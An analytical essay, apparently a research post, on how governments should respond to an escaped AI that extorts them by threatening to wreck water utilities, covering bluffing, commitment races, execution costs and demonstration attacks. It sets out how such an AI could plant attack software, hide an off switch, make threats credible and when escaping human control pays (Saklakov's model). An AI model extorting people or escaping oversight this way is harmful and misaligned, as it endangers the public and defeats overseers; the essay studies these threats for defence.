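
An AI that can't prove it has a binding device might still claim to have one. If officials can't tell a real device from an imaginary one, the AI gains 10 with either when they pay. If they refuse, a bluffer loses nothing, while an AI with a real device loses 2. The bluffer also doesn't have to break into the utilities. It might do better still by planting real software and secretly keeping a way to turn it off.

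The officials therefore need to estimate the probability that the attack would follow a refusal. Leaving aside the effect on later threats, they lose 10 if they pay, and their expected loss if they refuse is 100 times that probability. Refusing has the lower expected loss if the probability is below 10%.

Suppose the officials think, before investigating, that there is a 5% chance the AI has a working device. This number is only a guess, because the tests of current models can't supply it. The harm from refusing would then be at most 5 on average, and the officials would refuse.

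Engineers then find unfamiliar software in one utility's network. They estimate that a search would find something like this 80% of the time if the device were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, since the software might be ordinary malware or a decoy. To update their estimate, the officials multiply the original odds of 1 to 19 by the ratio of these two figures:

1/19 × 80/20 = 4/19.

Odds of 4 to 19 mean a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. If a working device were certain to attack, the expected loss from refusing would now be 17, and the officials should pay.

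But they also have to consider whether the AI can still stop the attack. Suppose they see a 50% chance that it has kept a hidden off switch, which it would use after a refusal to avoid losing 2. The chance of an attack is then half of 17.4%, or 8.7%, and refusing has a slightly lower expected loss than paying. If they thought the chance of an off switch was only 40%, the chance of an attack would be 10.4%, and paying would have the slightly lower expected loss.

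The decision also depends on how easily a bluffer could have produced the same evidence. If a bluffer would have planted a convincing decoy 80% of the time, finding the software would leave the officials' estimate at 5%. They should look for signs that only a real device would leave. A small demonstration attack would be stronger evidence of access, though it wouldn't show that the AI can't back down.

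### Mistaking a real device for a bluff

With an 8.7% chance of attack, officials who refuse will be wrong about one time in eleven or twelve. If they refuse when the attack is certain to follow, they lose 90 more than they would have by paying, whereas paying a bluffer loses them only the 10 they could have kept.

A run of successful refusals could make a government overconfident. Suppose one threat in twenty is backed by a real device that the AI can't stop. A government that refuses ten threats has a 60% chance of suffering no attack. Its officials might then conclude that AIs always bluff, although the eleventh threat would be just as dangerous as the first.

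Government officials have dismissed a real device before. Thompson's interviewer named two senior Americans who had thought a system like Perimeter was a fantasy: James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and George Shultz, who was secretary of state when it came into service. Thompson said they accepted it was real once they saw evidence. Their disbelief was understandable, since the Soviet Union had told them nothing about it, but it would have been dangerous if they had been planning an attack on Moscow.

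If a government is known to ignore every threat that lacks proof, real devices could also become more common. Bluffing would no longer work, but an AI that can build a real device and prove that it exists may still expect the government to give in.

Officials can follow a refusal policy without believing that the AI is bluffing. If their willingness to refuse depends on that belief, they may give in when engineers find a working device, which is when the policy is hardest to follow. Even if they refuse because a bluff seems likely, they should use the ten days to search the networks and prepare to run the pumps by hand.

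## Who commits first: races between threats and refusals

Some AIs will make threats even under a firm refusal policy, and *q* measures how many threats remain. Some come from AIs that committed themselves before they heard of the policy, and others from AIs that wrongly expect officials to abandon it. The rest come from AIs that expect officials to follow the policy but threaten anyway, because they have decided not to let a target's policy affect what they do.

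More capable AIs would probably make fewer mistakes. But they might not make fewer threats of the other kinds, because an AI that understands commitment can see an advantage in binding itself before it learns what the target has done.

### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation would suffer too much. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do.

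"First" refers here to what each agent has learned, not to order in time. If a government passes a law against concessions in January and an AI that has not heard of it binds itself in March, the law did not influence the AI.

Learning takes time, so the race pushes agents to commit while they still know little. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The pot grows as long as they continue, but each does better by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, everyone would benefit if all agents learned more first, but each gains by committing early.

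His main example involves two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

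These definitions can produce very different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to the second definition and B to the first, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war when they meet, perhaps many years later.

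The two AIs fought because they disagreed about what to refuse. Both had adopted something close to a refusal policy, and neither had set out to extort anything.

One objection is that a capable AI would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the AI may commit before it has the relevant capability, because the race favors committing early. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight damaging battles over them. He answers that people can't bind themselves by editing their own code, and that an AI may be harder to retaliate against and have less of a reputation to protect. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked.

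Kokotajlo said in 2019 that he wasn't certain commitment races were a big problem. His argument applies best to agents that can bind themselves quickly and easily. A government can't, which protects it from rash commitments but also makes it likely to commit late.

### Economic models of incompatible commitments

Economists had studied the same problem in human bargaining. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's remarks on commitment into a formal model, which Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, sets out in a slightly simplified form. Two players divide a sum of money in two stages:

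1. Both announce demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the sum, each gets what it asked for and they split anything left over.
2. If the demands don't fit, each player privately learns what it would lose by backing down. The loss is either zero or more than the whole sum. Each then sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, and if both stick, both get nothing.

A player with the larger loss won't back down, because doing so would be worse than getting nothing. Each player has the larger loss with probability *k*. Dutta shows that, for any *k*, there is an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands and end up with nothing with probability *k*². If *k* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk that they end up with nothing.

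Weak commitments make the risk unavoidable because they give neither player much reason to be careful. Suppose the sum is 10 and *k* is 20%. A player who demands 9 and holds to it will succeed 80% of the time if the other gives way whenever it can do so without penalty. That brings 7.2 on average, compared with 5 from an equal split. The other player can reason in the same way, and both are stuck only 4% of the time.

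A 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen leads to worse outcomes. In this model, a player's attempt to commit succeeds or fails by chance, and the player cannot later choose whether to stick to the commitment. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the model also lets players attempt commitments only before they negotiate. Under these assumptions, both players demand everything.

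Suppose two players are dividing a sum of 10, and an attempt to commit has an 80% chance of success. Suppose also that two uncommitted players split the sum equally, that an uncommitted player gives way to a committed one, and that trying to commit costs almost nothing.

| | Other player does not try to commit | Other player tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **You do not try** | 5 | 1 |
| **You try** | 9 | 1.8 |

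Trying to commit is better in both columns, so both players try. In 64% of cases, both succeed and get nothing. Each player averages 1.8 but could have had 5.

If commitments never failed, a player who knew the other would commit would gain nothing by trying to commit too. One player could then take everything without conflict, although Ellingsen and Miettinen also found an outcome with a high probability of conflict. Doubt about whether a commitment will hold can therefore make conflict more likely. An AI that thinks a refusal policy might collapse has more reason to test it, and officials who think the AI may have kept a way to cancel its threat have more reason to keep refusing.

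Dutta's own results are more hopeful. In his model, the cost of backing down can take any value within a range, and both players learn the two costs almost exactly before deciding whether to stick to their demands. If both face the same cost, they never end in disagreement. Disagreement also disappears if their costs are independent but tend to be high. This is because a larger demand leaves less for the other side, which makes the other side more likely to hold out. Larger demands don't have this effect in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

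His example is a dispute in India over an anti-corruption bill. The activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible public demands before anyone knew which side the public would favour. Hazare then attracted huge support and would have lost credibility by giving way. Everyone could see from polls and rallies that the government had less to lose, so it backed down. A refusal policy might fail in the same way if a threat arrived and the public turned out to care more about the water supply than about the policy.

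Dutta's model requires a stage at which both sides can still back down. An AI that has destroyed its means of stopping the attack has removed that stage. Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but a government and an escaped AI would hardly have that familiarity.

People in laboratories do much better than the theory predicts, even when they can't undo their commitments. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. One proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. In theory, a selfish responder would insist on 10 euros, but most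 asked for about half. When both players could commit at the same time, they again chose about half, and in the late rounds almost every pair reached a deal.

Chlaß and Miettinen think concern for reciprocity and equal opportunity best explains this. They also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew the proposer's commitment. People seem to avoid collisions because they share an idea of a fair split rather than by watching each other's commitments closely.

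AI systems that learned from human writing might share that idea, which would help them divide a resource that both sides have some claim to. But in the water utilities case, the government thinks the fair payment is zero, and splitting the AI's demand equally would still reward the threat.

### Two AIs that each demand 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs each build a successor locked into demanding 60% of a resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has built. By the time they check, the demands add up to 120% and neither AI can change its successor.

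It seems that each AI could avoid this by adding a condition, such as "I demand 60%, but I will withdraw if you have also committed." DiGiovanni explains that the AIs might leave the condition out because, if the other side learns of it, that side can safely make a high demand.

The payoffs below assume that a fight leaves both with nothing and that two AIs that both withdraw share equally. A's share comes first.

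| | B stays firm | B withdraws if demands clash |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays firm** | (0, 0) | (60, 40) |
| **A withdraws if demands clash** | (40, 60) | (50, 50) |

A does better by staying firm if it expects B to withdraw, and by withdrawing if it expects B to stay firm. This is the game of chicken again, except that the AIs are now choosing whether to include a condition instead of how much to demand. They may also make this choice before either can see what the other has done. Renegotiation avoids the problem because it changes only what happens after the demands clash.

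The same difficulty arises between a government and an AI. A legislature might forbid concessions except to an AI that irrevocably bound itself to a threat before it could have known of the law. It might make this exception because refusing such an AI would set off the harm without deterring the threat. But an AI that learns of the exception has a reason to bind itself and then pretend it hadn't known of the law, and officials would struggle to prove otherwise.

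An AI could also program its software not to attack any country that already had a law against paying, which would spare it pointless attacks. But every country that heard of this exemption would have a reason to pass such a law, so an AI hoping to be paid would leave the exemption out.

### How visible a refusal policy must be

Let *s* be the probability that the AI sees and believes the government's refusal policy before binding itself. Suppose the AI makes no threat if this happens, and otherwise binds itself and threatens regardless of the policy. Then *q* = 1 − *s*. Refusing is the better policy only if *q* is below 10%, so *s* must be above 90%.

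| Chance that the AI sees the policy in time (*s*) | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 |

This is a demanding standard for a public institution. Suppose there is a 97% chance that the AI has heard of the law, a 95% chance that it expects the law to stay in force, and a 95% chance that it doesn't suspect a secret exception. If these are independent, *s* is only about 88%, and the government would do slightly better by conceding.

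The calculation may be too pessimistic, because an AI that hasn't seen the policy might not make the threat. It needs a better than one in six chance of payment, and it may doubt that governments in general are that likely to pay. The required *s* would fall to about 82% if only half of the uninformed AIs made the threat, and to about 47% if only a tenth did. Other governments' records therefore matter, since an AI that knows nothing about one country will judge it by the rest.

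A published law raises *s* because an AI can learn of it without inside knowledge, and press coverage makes it likely to appear in training data. Adopting the law early matters more, because an AI might plant its software months before it sends a demand. The government's consistency affects whether the AI believes it will follow the law. If a government has a strict law but has quietly paid criminals to unlock its hospitals' computers, an AI may reasonably expect it to pay again.

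A secret exception to the law weakens deterrence only if AIs suspect it exists. A government might want one for catastrophic threats, and an AI that models officials well would expect this. If the AI puts the chance that an exception covers its own threat above one in six, the law doesn't deter it.

Slow legislatures lower *s* by leaving a long period in which AIs can bind themselves before any policy exists. Changes of government also lower it, because a new government may repeal the law, and an AI that expects this could set its software to make the demand after the election. A law that only a large majority can repeal would help, but it would also be harder to pass.

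Acting early is also risky, as the example of the two AIs with different ideas of fairness shows. A legislature in a hurry might define threats too broadly. If it banned any concession to an AI that says it will stop working, a hospital couldn't give more computing power to a scheduling system that said this, even if the request was reasonable. A narrower law, covering only demands backed by destruction or violence, would fail to deter some threats but would cause fewer needless conflicts.

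The AI can also influence *s* by choosing what to learn. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, agents can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. An agent might close its channel while it prepares a commitment, to show that the other side can't gain by committing first. He adds that this is risky, because the other side may do the same.

An AI planning extortion might likewise hand its attack to planted software before checking the target's law. But staying ignorant of the law would be hard, because breaking into a country's water utilities takes some study of the country, and a model trained on much of the public internet may know the law before it begins planning. More often, the AI would have to disregard a refusal policy it knew about.

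### Whether threateners can ignore refusals

People who trust refusal think a capable AI would not threaten a target committed to refusing, because the AI would gain nothing. On this view, *q* should fall as AIs become more capable, because the remaining threats would come mostly from mistakes.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, criticises a similar claim about bargaining. He says that Yudkowsky and others are overconfident in the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy, or if the other side reliably chooses the best response to yours. But you are not choosing the best response to the other side's policy, because that would let it exploit you, and it may refuse to do so for the same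 reason.

A refuser reasons that the AI will see the refusal policy and give up on the threat, but the AI can reason the same way that the government will see its irrevocable threat and give up on refusing. The logic therefore doesn't determine which of them should adapt. DiGiovanni writes in a comment below his post that someone committed to a high demand can use the refuser's own argument against the refuser.

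DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would all come to reason alike and so avoid the collision, because sharing a decision theory isn't enough. Two AIs could both follow functional decision theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts. They may also have trained against different opponents, and the best way to bargain depends on which opponents an agent expects to meet.

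Acting as an earlier self would have wished can save an agent from a merely thoughtless commitment, but it doesn't remove the conflict either. If both sides refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are in effect choosing at the same moment, and each will hold firm if it expects the other to yield. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he says these particular arguments don't establish it.

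An AI can also ignore only some facts about its target. DiGiovanni, citing the researcher Martín Soto, mentions that agents may rely on coarse information about each other because they fear that using detailed information would make them exploitable. For example, an AI might consider how often governments pay but disregard the law in any one country. A single country could then do little to deter it.

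*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would avoid this trap. The post mainly concerns superintelligences so far apart that they can bargain only by simulating each other. They have no urgent deadline, so each can think as long as it likes and commit before it looks at the other. Each also commits to a graded punishment, to limit the damage from a wrong guess.

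In the post's example, two sides divide a pie, and each plans to take 51%. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% its own share falls below 51%. Each side's punishment reduces the other's share, which triggers a little more punishment. The process settles at 47% each, since 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47, so the two sides waste 6% of the pie but don't go to war.

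The author first gave this a 75% chance of working and three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its refusal and yield to anyone who had made a binding commitment without knowing about the exception. The agent would avoid some disasters without rewarding anyone for learning about the exception. But if many agents added it, committing blindly would become advantageous, and the race would begin again. The author still thought graded punishment could keep small overlaps from escalating.

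One commenter argued that such exploitation would undermine itself, because if most of the agents that seem unable to bargain had made themselves that way to win, others would suspect all of them and stop yielding. That could happen in a population that learns from experience, but the first agents to refuse would bear the losses.

The graded scheme is of limited use to a government because it requires harm that both sides can adjust finely, and software that destroys either every control system or none can't be adjusted. An AI could threaten to damage one utility for each unit of computing power withheld, but it would have to design the threat that way.

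The symmetry argument seems logically correct, but the two sides don't have equal amounts at stake. An AI that threatens every target, whatever the target's policy, profits if more than one in six yields. A government that refuses every threat benefits only if its policy prevents more than nine in ten of the threats it would otherwise receive. With these payoffs, the AI can be wrong much more often and still benefit, and mutual stubbornness favours it.

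These thresholds also show how the government's side could win. If at least five in six targets refused, an AI would no longer gain by ignoring refusals, and even one that looked only at how often governments pay would have reason to stop. So many countries with fairly good laws might achieve more than one country with an excellent law.

### Testing models for hasty commitments

Whether AIs would race to commit is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far. In April 2026 DiGiovanni proposed testing whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. The tests would start with ordinary chats, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then to simulated diplomacy. They would include cases where the user asks for the commitment, and where a model has the time and tools to learn more first but doesn't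 use them. The plan links to a preliminary example but gives no failure rates.

He expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. He also reports, from experience rather than measurement, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. A model that can't follow those arguments might lock in a demand because it overlooked the alternative, rather than because it was trying to win a race.

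The planned tests concern bargaining in general. Estimating *s* would take a more specific experiment, in which a model plays an extortionist and can look up the target's policy before setting off a device that it can't stop. Researchers could count how often the model checked the policy, and how often it set off the device after reading that the target never pays. They could then vary the target's record of past payments to see whether the model relied on the law or on that record.

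## What carrying out a threat costs an AI, and what a demonstration attack proves

Whether an AI gains by ignoring refusals depends on how much it loses when a target refuses. In the water utilities case this execution cost is 2, so the threat is worth making if the chance of payment is above about 17%. If it were 50, the chance would have to be above about 83%, so a government that gave way 80% of the time would still deter the AI.

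The AI's own losses from carrying out the threat matter mostly before it binds itself. After that, the officials choose between −10 and −100 however much the AI would lose. Its losses matter again only if it has kept a hidden way to stop the attack, because an AI with more to lose is more likely to stop it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well: the threatener can gain much more than it can lose, the target can lose much more by refusing than it can save, and the harm would hurt the target much more than the threatener. The water utilities threat meets all three. The AI could gain 10 or lose 2. The government could save 10 by refusing, or lose a further 90. The attack would hurt the government fifty times as much as it would hurt the AI.

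### What an AI would lose by attacking

Part of what an AI loses by carrying out a threat is the resources the attack uses. An AI that has already planted its software used most of those resources before it sent the demand, so it loses little more by letting the software run, whereas a kidnapper who kills a hostage takes on a new risk of a long prison sentence. The AI's attack does, however, show engineers which flaw it used, and they can then close that flaw in every other network. Copies of one system probably hide in similar ways, so investigators who found one copy might learn how to find the rest. An AI that depended on its copies staying hidden could lose far more than 2.

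The AI also loses something by preparing the threat, whether or not the target gives in. If it loses 1 by breaking into the utilities, it needs the chance that the target gives in to be above 25%, instead of 17%. Even if it lost nothing by attacking, it would need a chance above 10%. Better network security can therefore deter an AI that would lose nothing by attacking, as long as the AI would break in only to make the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that threateners might also make larger threats and demands when preparation takes more resources.

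An attack also destroys the AI's hostage. A kidnapper who kills his only hostage has nothing left to bargain with, but an AI with access to many networks can wreck one and still threaten the others. A firm refusal policy removes one reason to spare the hostage, because if the government will never pay, the AI loses no income by destroying the water supply. The intact supply still has some value as a shield if officials hold back from hunting the AI because they fear for the water.

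An AI may also be harder to retaliate against than a person, as Kokotajlo notes in *The Commitment Races problem*. Goldstein writes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and that chemical and biological weapons may not harm them. He mainly worries that AIs and humans would lack shared limits on how to fight a war, but these differences also leave a government with fewer targets.

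AI systems run on chips in buildings that people supply with electricity, network connections, spare parts and, in some cases, cooling water. An AI that doesn't have its own factories and power stations can't run for long without these supplies. A human gang can survive a week without electricity more easily than a computer can. A government would have difficulty finding the right machines, or switching off enough machines to matter without hurting itself more than the AI.

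*Factors of extortion scenarios* shows how such a counterthreat changes the numbers. Alice threatened to press a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money unless he paid her $1,000. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, her button in effect costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and costs Bob $11,000. Bob's loss is then 4.4 times Alice's, down from 20 times. By the formula from the earlier sections, Alice now needs a chance of payment above 71%, up from 33%.

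Suppose the government in the water utilities case could respond to an attack by closing data centres, which would harm the AI by 10 and the economy by 5. Refusal would then lead to payoffs of (−105, −12), and the AI would need a chance of payment above 55% to expect a gain from making the threat. Like Bob, the government would have to carry out its counterthreat when doing so no longer prevented anything. The essay suggests that people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. Safety alone might also give a government reason to shut down an AI that had just attacked it, and then it would need no commitment.

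The prospect of retaliation discourages an AI from carrying out its threat only if the retaliation depends on the attack. If the government would hunt down the AI just for making the threat, the AI has little more to fear from carrying it out. The essay suggests punishing threats themselves to discourage others from making them. This makes sense as deterrence, but an AI that already expects the full punishment for its threat has less reason to use a hidden off switch.

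Carrying out a threat gives an AI a reputation that makes its later threats more credible but makes others less willing to cooperate or trade with it. According to the essay, the damage would probably outweigh the benefit in most cases. An escaped AI might care less about its reputation than a human criminal would, because it could pose as a different system the next day. Kokotajlo adds that an AI might not believe it lives among other powerful agents who would bully it if it looked weak. He offers this as a reason an AI might give in to threats, but such an AI would also have little reason to care what others thought of its own threats.

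An AI with legitimate work would have more to lose. If one copy of a commercial model destroyed a water supply, customers and regulators might switch off every copy, even those uninvolved in the attack, because they share the same character. Employers don't usually dismiss a human criminal's colleagues on those grounds.

If the AI has other targets, its reputation could make the attack profitable. Suppose it is threatening 50 other utilities for 10 each, and destroying one water supply would raise the chance that each of them pays by two percentage points. The attack would bring in an average of 50 × 0.02 × 10 = 10 and cost the AI 2. The first utility's refusal wouldn't stop the attack, because the AI would profit from making an example of it. If the AI knew the other 50 would never pay, it would gain nothing from the attack and lose 2.

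### When the attack costs nothing, or pays

The table shows the water utilities threat with three execution costs. The government still loses 10 by paying and 100 in an attack.

| Execution cost (*c*) | Payoffs after an attack (target, AI) | What an AI that is free to choose does after a refusal | Chance of payment that makes the threat worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−100, −2) | Drops the matter | Above one in six |
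| 0 | (−100, 0) | Could do either | Anything above zero |
| −5 | (−100, +5) | Attacks | None needed |

If the AI would lose 2 by carrying out its threat, a refusal policy can deter it even if it somewhat doubts the policy. An AI that would lose nothing has no reason to hold back unless it is certain that officials will refuse. If it sees even a 1% chance that they will give in, the threat brings it 0.1 on average. No government can make its policy that believable, so refusal would deter such an AI only if the AI had something to lose by preparing or sending the threat.

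A very powerful AI would come close to this case. Goldstein notes that the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows, which is why he limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. Similarly, Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country whose AI gave it an overwhelming advantage could make credible threats and lose almost nothing by doing so, because its victims would have almost no chance of winning a fight.

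If an AI gains more than it loses by attacking, it wants to attack. It might hope to frighten other targets, as above, or to disable people who are trying to shut it down. It doesn't need a dead-man switch, because it will choose to attack after a refusal, and it would have attacked even if it had never thought of making a demand. Its message is therefore a warning, even if worded as a threat, and refusing has no deterrent effect.

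Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by turning on the people who control it. In his model, an AI earns the same reward in every period that it keeps running, and people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It can escape their control for good by paying a cost once. It values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of what it would be worth now. Measured in periods' worth of reward, escape is worthwhile if it costs less than

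γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The first term is the value of operating free of human control from the next period onwards, and the second is the value of staying under human control. For a patient AI with γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. If escape cost it only 1, it would gain nearly 48, so its *c* in the table would be about −48. For a less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the limit is only about 3.7. An AI with γ at 0.5 and a 50% risk of shutdown wouldn't escape even if escape cost nothing.

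Saklakov also proves that peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off confronting people, for example because its designers gave it a strong aversion to harming them. Otherwise, people will foresee the confrontation and try to shut the AI down first.

His model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which may make confrontation look much more attractive than it is. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient AI would need at least a 51% chance of success even if confrontation had no other downside, since 0.51 × 99 is about 50. Most threats also don't fit the model, because carrying them out wouldn't free the AI from human control. Destroying a water supply wouldn't, for example, though destroying the communications of the agency hunting it might.

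The model does show how a threat could turn into a warning. Before the AI sends its message, it might face a 1% risk of shutdown per period. Afterwards, with investigators looking for it, the risk might be 50%. The most reward it would give up to escape then rises from about 49 periods' worth to 97. If attacking would help it escape, an AI that was bluffing when it wrote the message might want to attack a week later.

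### Whether payment could buy safety from an AI that wants to attack

Suppose the AI would gain 5 from attacking, and officials pay the 10 it demands. The AI can take the money and attack anyway, which leaves it with 15 and the government with −110. A device that attacks unless the payment arrives doesn't prevent this, because the AI could still attack by some other route. Officials will easily believe that this AI will attack if they refuse, but it also has to convince them that it won't attack if they pay.

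Regular payments might work better than a single one. In Shavell and Spier's model, a victim may pay a threatener who would profit from doing the harm, as long as the threatener always has another payment to wait for. Suppose the AI values a payment next month at 90% of the same payment now. A monthly payment of *x*, starting next month, is then worth 9*x* to it, so it would rather wait than attack for a gain of 5 if *x* is above about 0.56. If it also expects a 10% chance of shutdown each month, the payments are worth only about 4.3*x*, and the payment needed rises to about 1.2 a month. The government therefore has to pay more to prevent an attack if it is also hunting the AI. Even at 1.2 a month, the government would take about seven years to pay as much as the attack would cost.

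Such payments don't reward this AI for making a threat, because it would have attacked without threatening first. But they could reward imitators, since an AI that would lose 2 by attacking has an incentive to claim that it would gain 5, and officials can't easily check by inspecting it.

A government could instead try to remove the AI's reason for attacking. If the AI fears shutdown, for example, officials might promise to leave it running. Goldstein explains that deals like this are difficult because accepting an off switch weakens the AI and removing one strengthens it, so each side fears that the other will use its new advantage to demand better terms. He compares this to Israel's conflict over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. If no deal is possible, meeting the AI's demand might still delay the attack. Otherwise, the government should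 put its effort into defence.

### What a limited attack can show

An AI that wants people to believe its threat might first do some smaller harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions partly carrying out a threat as a way to show commitment. This isn't possible in one of the essay's examples, where an AI tells an engineer to connect it to the internet or it will kill him if it ever takes over the world. The AI can't carry out any part of the threat before taking over, and afterward it would no longer need the threat.

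The AI in the water utilities case could stop the pumps in one small town for a day. The outage would show that it can reach that town's control systems. Whether it can reach other towns' systems depends on how similar they are, and officials know more about that than the AI might expect. The outage would also show that the AI is willing to inconvenience a town, which is weak evidence that it would destroy a country's water supply.

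Showing that the attack needs no further orders is harder. The AI might announce that the pumps will stop at noon on Friday unless officials post a certain number on a website. If they don't post it and the pumps stop, the software may have acted alone, or the AI may have sent it an order at noon. If engineers had cut the town's outside connections on Thursday, an outage on Friday would show that the software can act alone. But it would not show that the AI has no way to stop the main attack, since the AI could have set a timer in one town and kept control everywhere else.

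### Why a cheap attack proves little about willingness

Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might convince rivals that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They review how countries make promises and threats believable, drawing on work by the political scientist James Fearon. They distinguish sunk costs, which a party incurs immediately whatever it does later, from tying hands, which leaves it worse off if it goes back on its word. Mobilising troops does some of both, because it uses up money at once and puts the country in a better position to fight.

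A sunk cost doesn't change what the party bearing it will want to do later. It is useful only as evidence of what kind of party that is, and only if a bluffer would be less willing to bear the same cost. For this reason, Patell and Guest think sunk costs are a poor way to demonstrate restraint. An aggressive country on its way to overwhelming power would gain even more than a peaceful one from seeming harmless, so it would accept the same costs and wait.

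Demonstration attacks can fail in the same way. Suppose one AI would lose 2 by carrying out its full threat and another would lose 50, perhaps because investigators would find its copies. A demonstration would raise the chance of payment by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4 to either AI. If each would lose a tenth as much from a demonstration as from the full attack, the first would lose 0.2 and the second 5, so only the first will demonstrate. Officials who see the demonstration can conclude that the AI has little to lose. If the loss is instead a hundredth of that from the full attack, the two AIs would lose 0.02 and 0.5, so both will demonstrate. Officials then learn that the AI can attack, but not how much it would lose by carrying out the full threat.

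An AI's preparations for what comes after an attack might be better evidence that it isn't bluffing. Patell and Guest describe costs that a party can partly recover later, and they take their example from other research on signalling. A country that builds bomb shelters spends money on them now and recovers some of the value if war comes, because the shelters save lives. An AI could similarly move its copies to safer machines or store up computing power before its deadline. A bluffer that never planned to attack would get little in return. But an AI that expected the government to hunt it after a bluff would prepare in much the same way, so officials shouldn't treat these preparations as strong evidence that it will attack.

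### Updating on a demonstration

Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that the AI has planted software it can't stop, a 15% chance that it has planted software it would call off after a refusal, and an 80% chance that it has planted nothing. The AI then says it will stop the pumps in one town, and the pumps stop. An AI with software in the networks would manage this 90% of the time, while one without it would succeed only 3% of the time, by bribing an employee or taking credit for an ordinary fault.

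Multiplying each probability by the chance of the outage and rescaling gives the last column.

| What the AI has | Probability before | Chance of the outage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software it can't stop | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| Software it would call off | 15% | 90% | 66% |
| No software | 80% | 3% | 12% |

The chance that the AI can attack has risen from 20% to 88%. This raises the chance that an attack would follow a refusal from 5% to 22%, and the expected loss from refusing from 5 to 22. If we ignore the effect on later threats, officials who were right to refuse before the outage would now do better to pay.

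The outage did this without providing any evidence about commitment. Software the AI can't stop is still a third as likely as software it would call off, so more outages of the same kind could never raise the chance of an attack above 25%. To raise it further, the AI would need to give a demonstration that an AI that could stop its software would be less likely to give. For example, if an outage in a disconnected town were three times as likely with software the AI couldn't stop as with software it would call off, the chance would rise to about 50%.

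### The debate over demonstrating the atomic bomb

In 1945, American officials and scientists considered demonstrating the atomic bomb before using it on a city. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence raised the idea on 31 May at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use. The committee rejected it because members feared that the bomb might be a dud, that Japan might move American prisoners to the site or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon might lose its power to shock.

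Two of these objections apply to any announced demonstration. If it fails, the threatener looks weaker than if it had said nothing, and the announcement gives the target time to interfere. For example, if an AI named the town whose pumps it would stop, engineers could get there before it acted.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago, proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. Their main aim was an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race, and they thought other countries would trust the United States more if it had shown the bomb without using it. They didn't rule out using it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, since ordinary bombing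 had already burned much of its largest cities.

Five days later, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The four physicists also said they had no special competence in political or military problems.

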